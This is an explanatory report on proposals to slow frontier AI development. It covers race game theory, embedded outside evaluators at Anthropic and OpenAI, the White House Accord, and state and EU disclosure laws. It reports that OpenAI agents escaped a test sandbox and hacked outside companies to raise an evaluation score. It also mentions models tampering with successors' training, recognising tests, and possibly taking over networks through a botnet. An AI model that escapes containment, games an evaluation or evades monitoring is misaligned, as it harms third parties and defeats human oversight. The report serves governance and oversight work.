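# Institutions for slower, more open and more cooperative AI development

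## What the institutions are meant to change

A handful of companies decide how quickly the most capable AI systems improve. They make most of these decisions in private, and each knows that its rivals face the same ones. Proposals for slower, more open and more cooperative AI development would change the conditions under which companies make these decisions. Some would give an outsider the right to delay development. Others would let outsiders see more of the work, or would make it less profitable to finish first. The proposed arrangements range from a contract with a team of evaluators to a treaty between states.

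The proposals concern frontier developers, meaning companies or state bodies that train AI systems at or near the highest current capability. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) covers five of them: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and xAI. All five use enormous amounts of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon, while the Google and Meta laboratories belong to parent companies with vast stocks of chips. Universities and public bodies produce few frontier models; industry produced more than 90 per cent of the notable ones in 2025, according to a Fudan University commentary on Stanford's *AI Index Report* for 2026.

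Chinese developers are not far behind American ones. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and a minimum of four. If that average holds, an American delay of six months would use up most of the lead. This is why so much of the argument is about an AI race, in which each developer gains by being first and so has a reason to spend less time on safety.

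### From training run to incident

An institution can act at four points: when a developer trains a model, when its staff begin to use the model, when the developer releases it to the public, and when something goes wrong.

Workers first collect, filter and clean the training data. In pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developers then refine the model by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, alternating this with tests until they are satisfied with the results. The experts estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. An institution could require notice of a large training run or cap the compute it uses. Runs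 of this size leave traces that outsiders can measure in chip orders, cloud contracts and electricity use.

Internal use is much harder to see. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a working system available only inside the organisation that developed it. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and the system may have permissions that no customer would get, such as changing the company's code or launching training runs. The most consequential internal use is AI research. If AI systems come to build their more capable successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, the most important decisions will be made during internal use, before any product exists. Yet internal use produces no customer complaints, press reviews or independent tests. Even *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer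 on governing internal deployment, acknowledges a significant information gap about how companies use their systems internally.

Most existing rules apply when a model is released. A developer can offer the model through a website or programming interface, where it can log what users do and withdraw access, or it can publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, after which nobody can recall it. Kwon and Casper trace the focus on release to product regulation, which rests on the assumption that danger begins when goods reach the market. In other fields, oversight starts earlier. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial protocols before testing begins. Waiting for release is also a weak approach because tests done beforehand do not reliably predict how a model will behave in the world.

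After release, developers monitor use and update the system. When an incident occurs, an institution can require prompt notice, investigate, or order the developer to withdraw the model. Incidents can also happen before release. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). A regulator with authority only over released products would have had no power over that test.

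At each of these points, "slower, more open and more cooperative" describes three design choices. "Slower" concerns who must agree before the developer takes the next step. Today that is usually the developer alone, but it could also be an evaluator, a regulator, a body of trustees or another government. Requiring their consent may lead to pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. It may also lead to a pause, which halts a defined kind of development for a fixed time or until a condition is met. If they agree quickly, it may cause hardly any delay. "More open" concerns who can see what the developer is doing, and can range from publishing everything to giving one inspector confidential access. "More cooperative" mostly concerns what a developer gains by being first, rather than its attitude.

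### Why each developer rushes

Early appeals for cooperation treated it as a matter of attitude. Participants at a 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, drew up 23 principles for AI, which more than 5,700 people have since signed. The fourth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) favours a research culture of "cooperation, trust, and transparency", and the fifth, on race avoidance, is that teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Another calls for strict safety and control measures on systems that improve themselves recursively.

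None of this was binding. The psychologist Joshua Greene, interviewed in *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration* (Conn, 2017), thought the point was to get people committed before anyone had a strong incentive to do otherwise. Others doubted that commitment would be enough. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes the computer scientist Susan Craw, who expected race avoidance to be difficult to police except through people accepting the principle.

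Two years later Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explained how well-meaning companies could still end up cutting corners. Testing takes time and money, and time is worth more when a rival is close. Every company might prefer a world in which all of them were careful, and each might still skimp. The three researchers, all then at OpenAI, set this out as a table of payoffs with letters for entries. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, supply numbers, in order to illustrate a view that they go on to reject. Here are their numbers for two developers, A and B:

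| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and nothing by being careful. A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

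Trusting B does not give A a reason to be careful, which is a problem for the Asilomar approach. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. Being careful is worth 3*p* to A, and rushing is worth 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 2*p*. Being careful is worth more only if *p* is greater than 2, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The payoffs themselves have to change. The next table shows what one developer receives under different rules. Only the order of the original numbers matters, so the sizes of these changes are illustrative.

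| Rule | Both careful | Careful alone | Rushes alone | Both rush | Care pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 | never |
| Penalty of 1.5 for rushing | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | ½ |
| A lone rusher hands 1.5 to its rival | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | ½ |
| Inspectors expose a rush a quarter of the way through | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | ½ |

A penalty lowers both payoffs from rushing by its expected amount, so a fine of 3 that reaches half of all offenders works like a certain fine of 1.5. A shared prize doesn't change the payoffs when both sides rush, but it narrows the gap between a lone rusher and the rival it overtakes. Inspection changes the same two payoffs as the shared prize, but through timing. If B rushes and A finds out a quarter of the way through, A can start to rush as well. B then gets the lone rusher's payoff for a quarter of the contest and the ordinary payoff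 of a race for the rest, which comes to 2.5. If A finds out only at the halfway mark, B gets 3, as much as it would have got by being careful, and being careful is no longer the better choice at any level of trust. Delayed detection also matters in the mathematical model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where hidden internal progress makes restraint harder to sustain.

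These rules leave developers free to rush, but they make care the better choice for a developer that thinks its rival will probably be careful too. Rushing is still the better choice for one that doubts it. So trust starts to matter once the payoffs have changed, and Askell and colleagues point out that both trust and distrust can reinforce themselves. A penalty above 2 would remove the need for trust, since rushing would then be the worse choice whatever the rival did.

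The drug industry gives some reason to think that payoffs can change in practice. Drug companies, like AI developers, gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make failures expensive enough to prevent this.

Many people at the companies now describe their position in similar terms. Axios reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for a coordinated slowdown. The heads of several companies backed slowing down in September.

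These numbers may not fit the real world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner as well. If so, rushing alone may be worth less than 3, and a developer that understood this would hold back without the threat of a penalty, provided it expected its rival to do the same. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) presents the opposite case. In a single round of its game, two unsafe players earned 2 each, while two safe players earned 1 each. Over the whole race, the safe pair could expect 59 points for every 68 that the unsafe pair would collect if nothing went wrong. Two unsafe players did worse than two safe ones only if the risk that accumulated during the race could exceed about 13 per cent.

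The dilemma therefore arises only when the danger is in a middle range. Developers who think the risk is small see no reason to slow down, so helping them coordinate will not change what they do. The public may still have a lot to lose in that case, because the payoffs in the table leave out harm to anyone but the developers. Only an outside authority could then make the developers slow down.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications. Being first may not be worth much if followers can copy the leader cheaply. Companies can take more or less care over safety, and may skimp on it without realising. The analysis also assumes that each company can see what the other does, which is doubtful for work inside a laboratory.

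### Where the aims pull apart

A price war has the same payoff table. Two firms would both earn more at high prices, but each gains by undercutting the other, and both end up worse off. Customers benefit from price wars, and competition law exists partly to stop firms from agreeing to avoid them. An agreement that stops developers from racing to cut spending on safety may use the same tools as a cartel, such as private talks, shared plans and mutual restraint. Askell and colleagues want companies to stop competing to spend less on safety but keep competing in research. The two are easy to separate in a shared test but much harder to separate in a joint delay, which holds back the product as well as the danger. The Asilomar principle on research culture gave no guidance on this because, as Conn noticed, it did not distinguish collaboration on safety from collaboration on development. Cooperation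 can also reduce openness if rivals make decisions in private meetings.

Openness also has a drawback, because a developer that explains how it made its model more capable helps its rivals catch up. The dilemma is worse when competitors are close. Askell and colleagues therefore reject full transparency as an ideal, and would withhold private data, some proprietary code and systems that are easy to misuse. Their argument depends on openness about conduct, such as whether a company ran its tests and how it decided to release. Such information can build trust without revealing how the model was built, though the two are not always easy to separate. Meanwhile, companies have become more secretive. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to the Fudan University commentary.

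Deliberation can protect the companies that are already ahead. A review that takes months and a staff of specialists is a minor burden for a rich company but may put a small one out of business, and approved products stay on sale while new applicants wait. This entrenchment might also reduce the pressure to rush. Askell and colleagues note that the wider the leader's margin, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. Someone who cared only about haste could therefore welcome a single dominant developer, but someone worried about concentrated power would consider that worse than the haste.

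People who accept all this still disagree about who should decide whether to slow down. The lightest proposals leave the decision with developers, but place outside evaluators in their offices or require developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. Stronger proposals would let a regulator or standards body delay a release, or would give the decision to trustees or panels of citizens. Some advocates think no national rule can hold while another country races, and want joint projects between states or limits on compute. Opponents reply that speed and competition protect the public better than delay does, and that society should focus on adapting. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether slowing down lowers the risk, whether openness makes a race less intense, whether rivals can cooperate legally, whether companies keep voluntary promises, and whether governments can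 check on one another.

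## Slowing by developers, with outside evaluators inside the companies

Developers schedule their own training runs, so they can slow down without waiting for a law. OpenAI did so in July 2026, after its agents broke out of a test and hacked other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training and was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", Axios reported. A regulator would have had to learn of the incident and find someone who understood it before acting.

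The best reasons for letting developers lead are that they see a new model before anyone else does, know which tests it failed, and can act on a suspicion too weak to justify a legal order. But they also make money by moving fast, and outsiders can't tell whether a company that promises to slow down is doing so. Developers who favour a slower pace have therefore proposed that companies slow down and let outside evaluators work inside them to check that they do.

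### From a warning to a plan

The public argument began on June 4, 2026, when Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a post about how much of its AI development its own models now do. Anthropic's engineers were shipping, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that went into the company's production systems, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Lines of code are a crude measure of research, and Anthropic presented the trend as an early step towards recursive self-improvement. It also warned that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk that people lose control of them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, read the post as a call for an industry-wide pause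 from a company worth almost $1 trillion that was about to sell shares to the public.

The employees' statement of July 28, "Pacing the Frontier", was more modest. It asked only that the US government help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that ever becomes necessary. The signers included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A week later the statement had more than 1,300 signers, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had endorsed it while asking for something stronger, "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). The conditional wording probably helped it gain support, since people who disagree about whether to slow development can still agree that the tools should exist, but it also meant that the signers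 hadn't promised to do anything.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to stop making their models more capable so quickly. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next ones. He was also alarmed by the July incident at OpenAI, in which a group of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a group of agents with the same faults and more skill could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought every developer should behave as though the incident had happened to it, since milder versions had occurred elsewhere, including at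 Anthropic.

Amodei had held a different view in January. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple. He also argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody had the means to force them to stop. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

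In November, Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but he gave up the claim about slowing. According to the summary in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he answers the worry about China by saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. But Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and a delay that long would use up more than the whole American lead unless Chinese developers also slowed down or tighter chip controls held them back.

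Amodei also explains why he did not want to slow down in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. He argues that the time would have been wasted, because models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception. Studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models, he says, do misbehave in ways that matter, and researchers can learn from them.

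This argument is stronger than it may seem, because it ties the value of a delay to what people can do with it. But the same reasoning could also support waiting. A researcher in 2029 might say the same of the models of 2026, and conclude that the useful time to slow down had only just come. The argument favours slowing now only if what researchers learn from today's models will still hold for much more capable ones, or if waiting for better models to study is too dangerous.

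### Amodei's first two steps

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm it. His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order.

In the first step, each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and Amodei asked governments to require it of the others. The second step is for developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of that would need government support, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. The third step is for democratic governments to seek agreements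 with authoritarian ones.

Evaluators come first because nobody can trust a promise to slow down without a way to check it. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Testing the finished model from outside doesn't solve this either. Until recently, outside evaluators often got only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late. Some of the worst failures may happen while the company is using a model internally, for example if the model tampers with its successor's training. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every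 use of the model and how staff respond to alarms, which no test of the model can reveal. Models can also notice that they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret. Apollo, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, argues that no test of a final version could have caught the July incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) replied within days that the comparison fails. Amodei had given METR, a nonprofit evaluator, as an example, but Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. SE Gyges also thought METR too small for the job and too close to the people it would be checking. METR has disclosed ties that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit: some of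 its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some laboratory staff.

The hardest objection to answer is that embedded evaluators lack authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, who works for a state that can punish the bank. An embedded evaluator works under a contract and can do little more than publish. Publication still has some value, because early exposure makes rushing less profitable even without a fine. But this works only if the evaluator reports quickly and in enough detail for a rival to act on.

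A company that takes the first step alone also runs a risk, because it accepts the burden of inspection and any resulting delay while its competitors accept neither. Amodei's answer is what he calls a race to the top, in which good practices spread because companies compete for staff and customers. He tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Altman's response fits this account, since he pledged on the day the essay appeared that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Amodei admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic in this way draws others into both races, towards safer practices and towards superintelligence, and he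 considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate".

State legislators had already suggested starting with an agreement, which is Amodei's second step. On September 3, the lead sponsors of what they regard as the three strongest state laws on frontier AI published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) through the New York State Assembly. They described the summer's incidents as a warning shot and called for a jointly negotiated, independently verified pacing framework. Under this approach, no developer would have to slow down alone, but the slowdown couldn't start until the negotiators agreed.

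### The White House Accord

The closest thing to a joint commitment came on September 29, when President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The six companies include all five leading American developers.

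The two-page text describes four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, both during training and after release, and make sure they do not break into other systems. A separate internal team should check that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from all these people and see that the company acts on them.

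Board oversight may be the most useful of the four, because it gives evaluators someone senior to take unwelcome findings to, and directors who have been warned in writing will find it harder to claim later that they didn't know. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the second step of Amodei's plan could begin at those meetings.

But the accord contains no penalties and names no enforcer. It created no new regulatory requirements, though the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord also doesn't limit the speed of development, so a company could comply fully and still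 train its next model as fast as its chips allowed.

The accord was also weaker than what the two chief executives had promised earlier in the month, since a company can hire an outside auditor without giving that auditor anything like an employee's access. This difference mattered when OpenAI published its terms.

### What the evaluators may see and say

Anthropic moved first, announcing on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a six-person team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR could publish its conclusions without a company veto. The team works in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also uses SecureBio, another outside evaluator,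 and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announcing agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers, and is studying whether training rewards such behaviour and whether monitors would catch it. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, is reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

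Three of these arrangements have fairly detailed public terms:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | On-site staff, six weeks |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
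| What the company may remove from a report | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may reveal about the limits | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions and other restrictions affect the conclusions | Which requests for access the company refused, and how that affected the conclusions |

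The right to describe the limits mattered on November 5, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR used its right to explain all this at the top of the report and to list the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss.

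Anthropic's reason is sensible but awkward for pacing, because the evidence that would best show how quickly a developer is moving may also help its rivals move faster. The public gets a judgement from people who have seen the evidence, plus a warning about how much is missing. That is much more than the company's own word, but a rival deciding whether to hold back cannot check the reasoning and so has to trust METR.

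Information from conversations with employees is even harder to publish. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo may not publish such information unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for part of a training run. If OpenAI won't attest to this, Apollo can look for proof in the records it has permission to see. If it finds none, it may say only that OpenAI declined to attest and how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm the kind of remark that evaluators are placed inside the company to hear.

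Transluce has published the fullest terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or go directly to the committee. Transluce's findings about the unreleased model it examines will go to the committee in an unredacted report but will not be made public.

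There is no settled system for funding independent evaluators and no standard for what they should see, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Transluce and its staff take no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides equipment and workspace. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. This principle is harder to apply to Accenture, whose business is helping companies and governments adopt AI. Anthropic said in the same announcement that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. An evaluator that refuses a developer's money stays financially independent of it but must find the money elsewhere, which limits how many people it can send.

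Critics of OpenAI's arrangement mostly complain about access. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and thought the evaluators well chosen, but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI had presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning the pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at another group, Nightingale, warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite result.

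OpenAI responds that access depends on what each evaluation needs. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, it lists model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers among what assessors may receive. It also calls the agreements a first phase. Transluce expects a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but the two sides have not settled the details. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise describes its work as a step in that direction, and treats the right to explain its limits publicly as essential.

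Limiting what an evaluator can examine does more harm than redacting its report. When Anthropic removes evidence from a METR report, METR has still seen that evidence and can say whether its conclusion depends on it. But nobody outside OpenAI knows what an evaluator would have found in the rest of the company's training when OpenAI confines it to one part of one run. The difference matters most for pacing, because a company could hide a speedup in the runs it hadn't opened to evaluators.

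### Turning the promise into law

In November, Amodei called for legislation with five elements. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits so that recursive self-improvement never becomes complete, and would control the pace of frontier development more generally. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei added that a federal law should mainly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. He did not think lawsuits alone would make companies careful enough.

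Speed limits are the most novel of the five and the hardest to specify, because AI progress has no agreed unit like kilometres per hour. Even with close access, METR found that much of the evidence on how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about how to combine it. If a law capped "acceleration", companies and regulators would argue over how to measure it.

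An alternative is to delay particular steps in development. Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before staff can use a newly trained frontier model for research, and has put off its next frontier pre-training run until at least January 2027, EconoTimes reported. The wait directly slows the loop in which one model helps to build the next. If each generation takes 180 days to produce its successor, and work on the successor cannot begin until the wait is over, the cycle lasts 194 days and progress slows by about 7 per cent. If AI shortened the cycle to 14 days, the same wait would double it and halve the speed. However fast AI made the work, the wait would limit development to 26 generations a year.

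Such a rule would therefore be a small burden now and a larger one as recursive self-improvement takes hold, when the delay would be most useful. An embedded evaluator could check compliance by comparing two dates. However, the rule limits the number of steps and not their size, so 26 large improvements in a year could still be far too many. Staff could also shorten the effective delay by using an older model to start on the successor while they wait. Lawmakers would have to define when a model counts as new, or a company could call each one an update to the last.

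OpenAI has proposed limits tied to human capabilities instead, according to the same report. Such a threshold addresses the size of the steps, because it takes effect when a model reaches a given level of skill, however long that took. But it relies on tests that a model may recognise as tests, and companies would have a reason to prefer measurements that kept them below the threshold.

Anthropic's postponed training run doesn't require such a definition, and it is the clearest case so far of a developer deliberately slowing down. Unless other developers delay too, though, they can use the same weeks to catch up or pull ahead.

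## Duties to disclose: safety frameworks, risk reports and incident notices

Disclosure laws apply to every company above a threshold, whereas embedded evaluators need a developer's consent and see only what it agrees to show. The laws require developers to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which safeguards each capability requires. Developers must also produce some form of risk report, a written assessment of the dangers their models pose and the safeguards against them, and notify officials after a serious incident.

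### The case for publishing first

People outside a company, including voters, legislators and judges, can't weigh a risk they know nothing about. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that the science isn't yet advanced enough to support the auditing and verification people are discussing. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and companies' claims about this are too vague to confirm or refute, so an auditor has no standard to audit against. She thinks the field first needs much more concrete evidence, published so that other people can draw their own conclusions from it.

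She expects publication to help safety researchers learn from competitors. Companies find it hard, socially and legally, to share detailed information with each other in private, so their researchers mostly rely on public documents, which rarely give enough detail to copy a method. She also expects publication to bring in scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but would gain much less than company employees from faster development. It would expose bad evaluators too, because nobody can judge the quality of an investigation from its verdict alone.

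Disclosure rules also burden developers less than licensing does. A developer that has to publish a framework can start its next training run as soon as it has done so, whereas one that needs a licence must wait for approval from an official who understands the model. If a disclosure rule turns out to be misguided, developers will mostly have wasted time on paperwork.

The light burden of disclosure rules has mattered in politics. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the disclosure law SB 53 a year later, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York also weakened its law before finalizing it, dropping third-party audits and whistleblower protection and lowering the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE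 Act)*. But a rule may be easy to pass because it doesn't constrain anyone very much. California's legislators seem to have known this, since their findings in *California SB 53* (2025) give more transparency as the aim but add that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

### What the laws require

The most important rules come from California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53 was the first American state law written specifically for frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, follows it closely. In the European Union, the AI Act sets the binding duties, and the safety and security chapter of a code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet them.

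| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (code of practice, safety chapter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | AI Act duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026; signing the code is voluntary |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
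| What the public gets | The framework, and a report on each new model | The framework, and a report on each new model | Summaries of the framework and model report, where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| What only officials get | Summaries of the risk from internal use; incident reports | Incident reports | The full framework and model report; incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
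| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who work on the gravest risks, and an anonymous internal channel | Nothing in the Act | A promise not to retaliate, plus the EU's general whistleblower law |

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model above both compute thresholds in 2027. Its framework should already be on its website. In California, the framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company must follow the framework and publish any material change to it, with reasons, within 30 days.

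While the company uses the model internally, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. This is one of the few duties that apply before a model has customers. When the company sells the model in Europe, it gives the EU's AI Office a model report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. In California, it publishes a shorter report by the day of release, which includes the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

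New York requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours, which Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call a marked departure from California's 15 days. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, the report must include the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and members of the public can also file one. The EU code's deadline depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

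Because of the revenue threshold, a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing and uses all its compute to build its own successor models would escape most of the American duties, even though secrecy about internal use is worst at such laboratories. California would still require it to report critical incidents. The EU's test is based on compute rather than revenue, but its duties mostly apply to models that a company places on the market.

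SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovered a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking, and building a risky model may not be illegal. This gap matters because staff are often the only people who could contradict a company's false report.

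The American fines are small. For a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, California's maximum for one violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is negligible. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that the Act gives private parties no right to sue, so only the state can bring a case in New York. New York has an advantage in its new office within the Department of Financial Services, which has broad power to write detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The office could tighten the requirements without new legislation.

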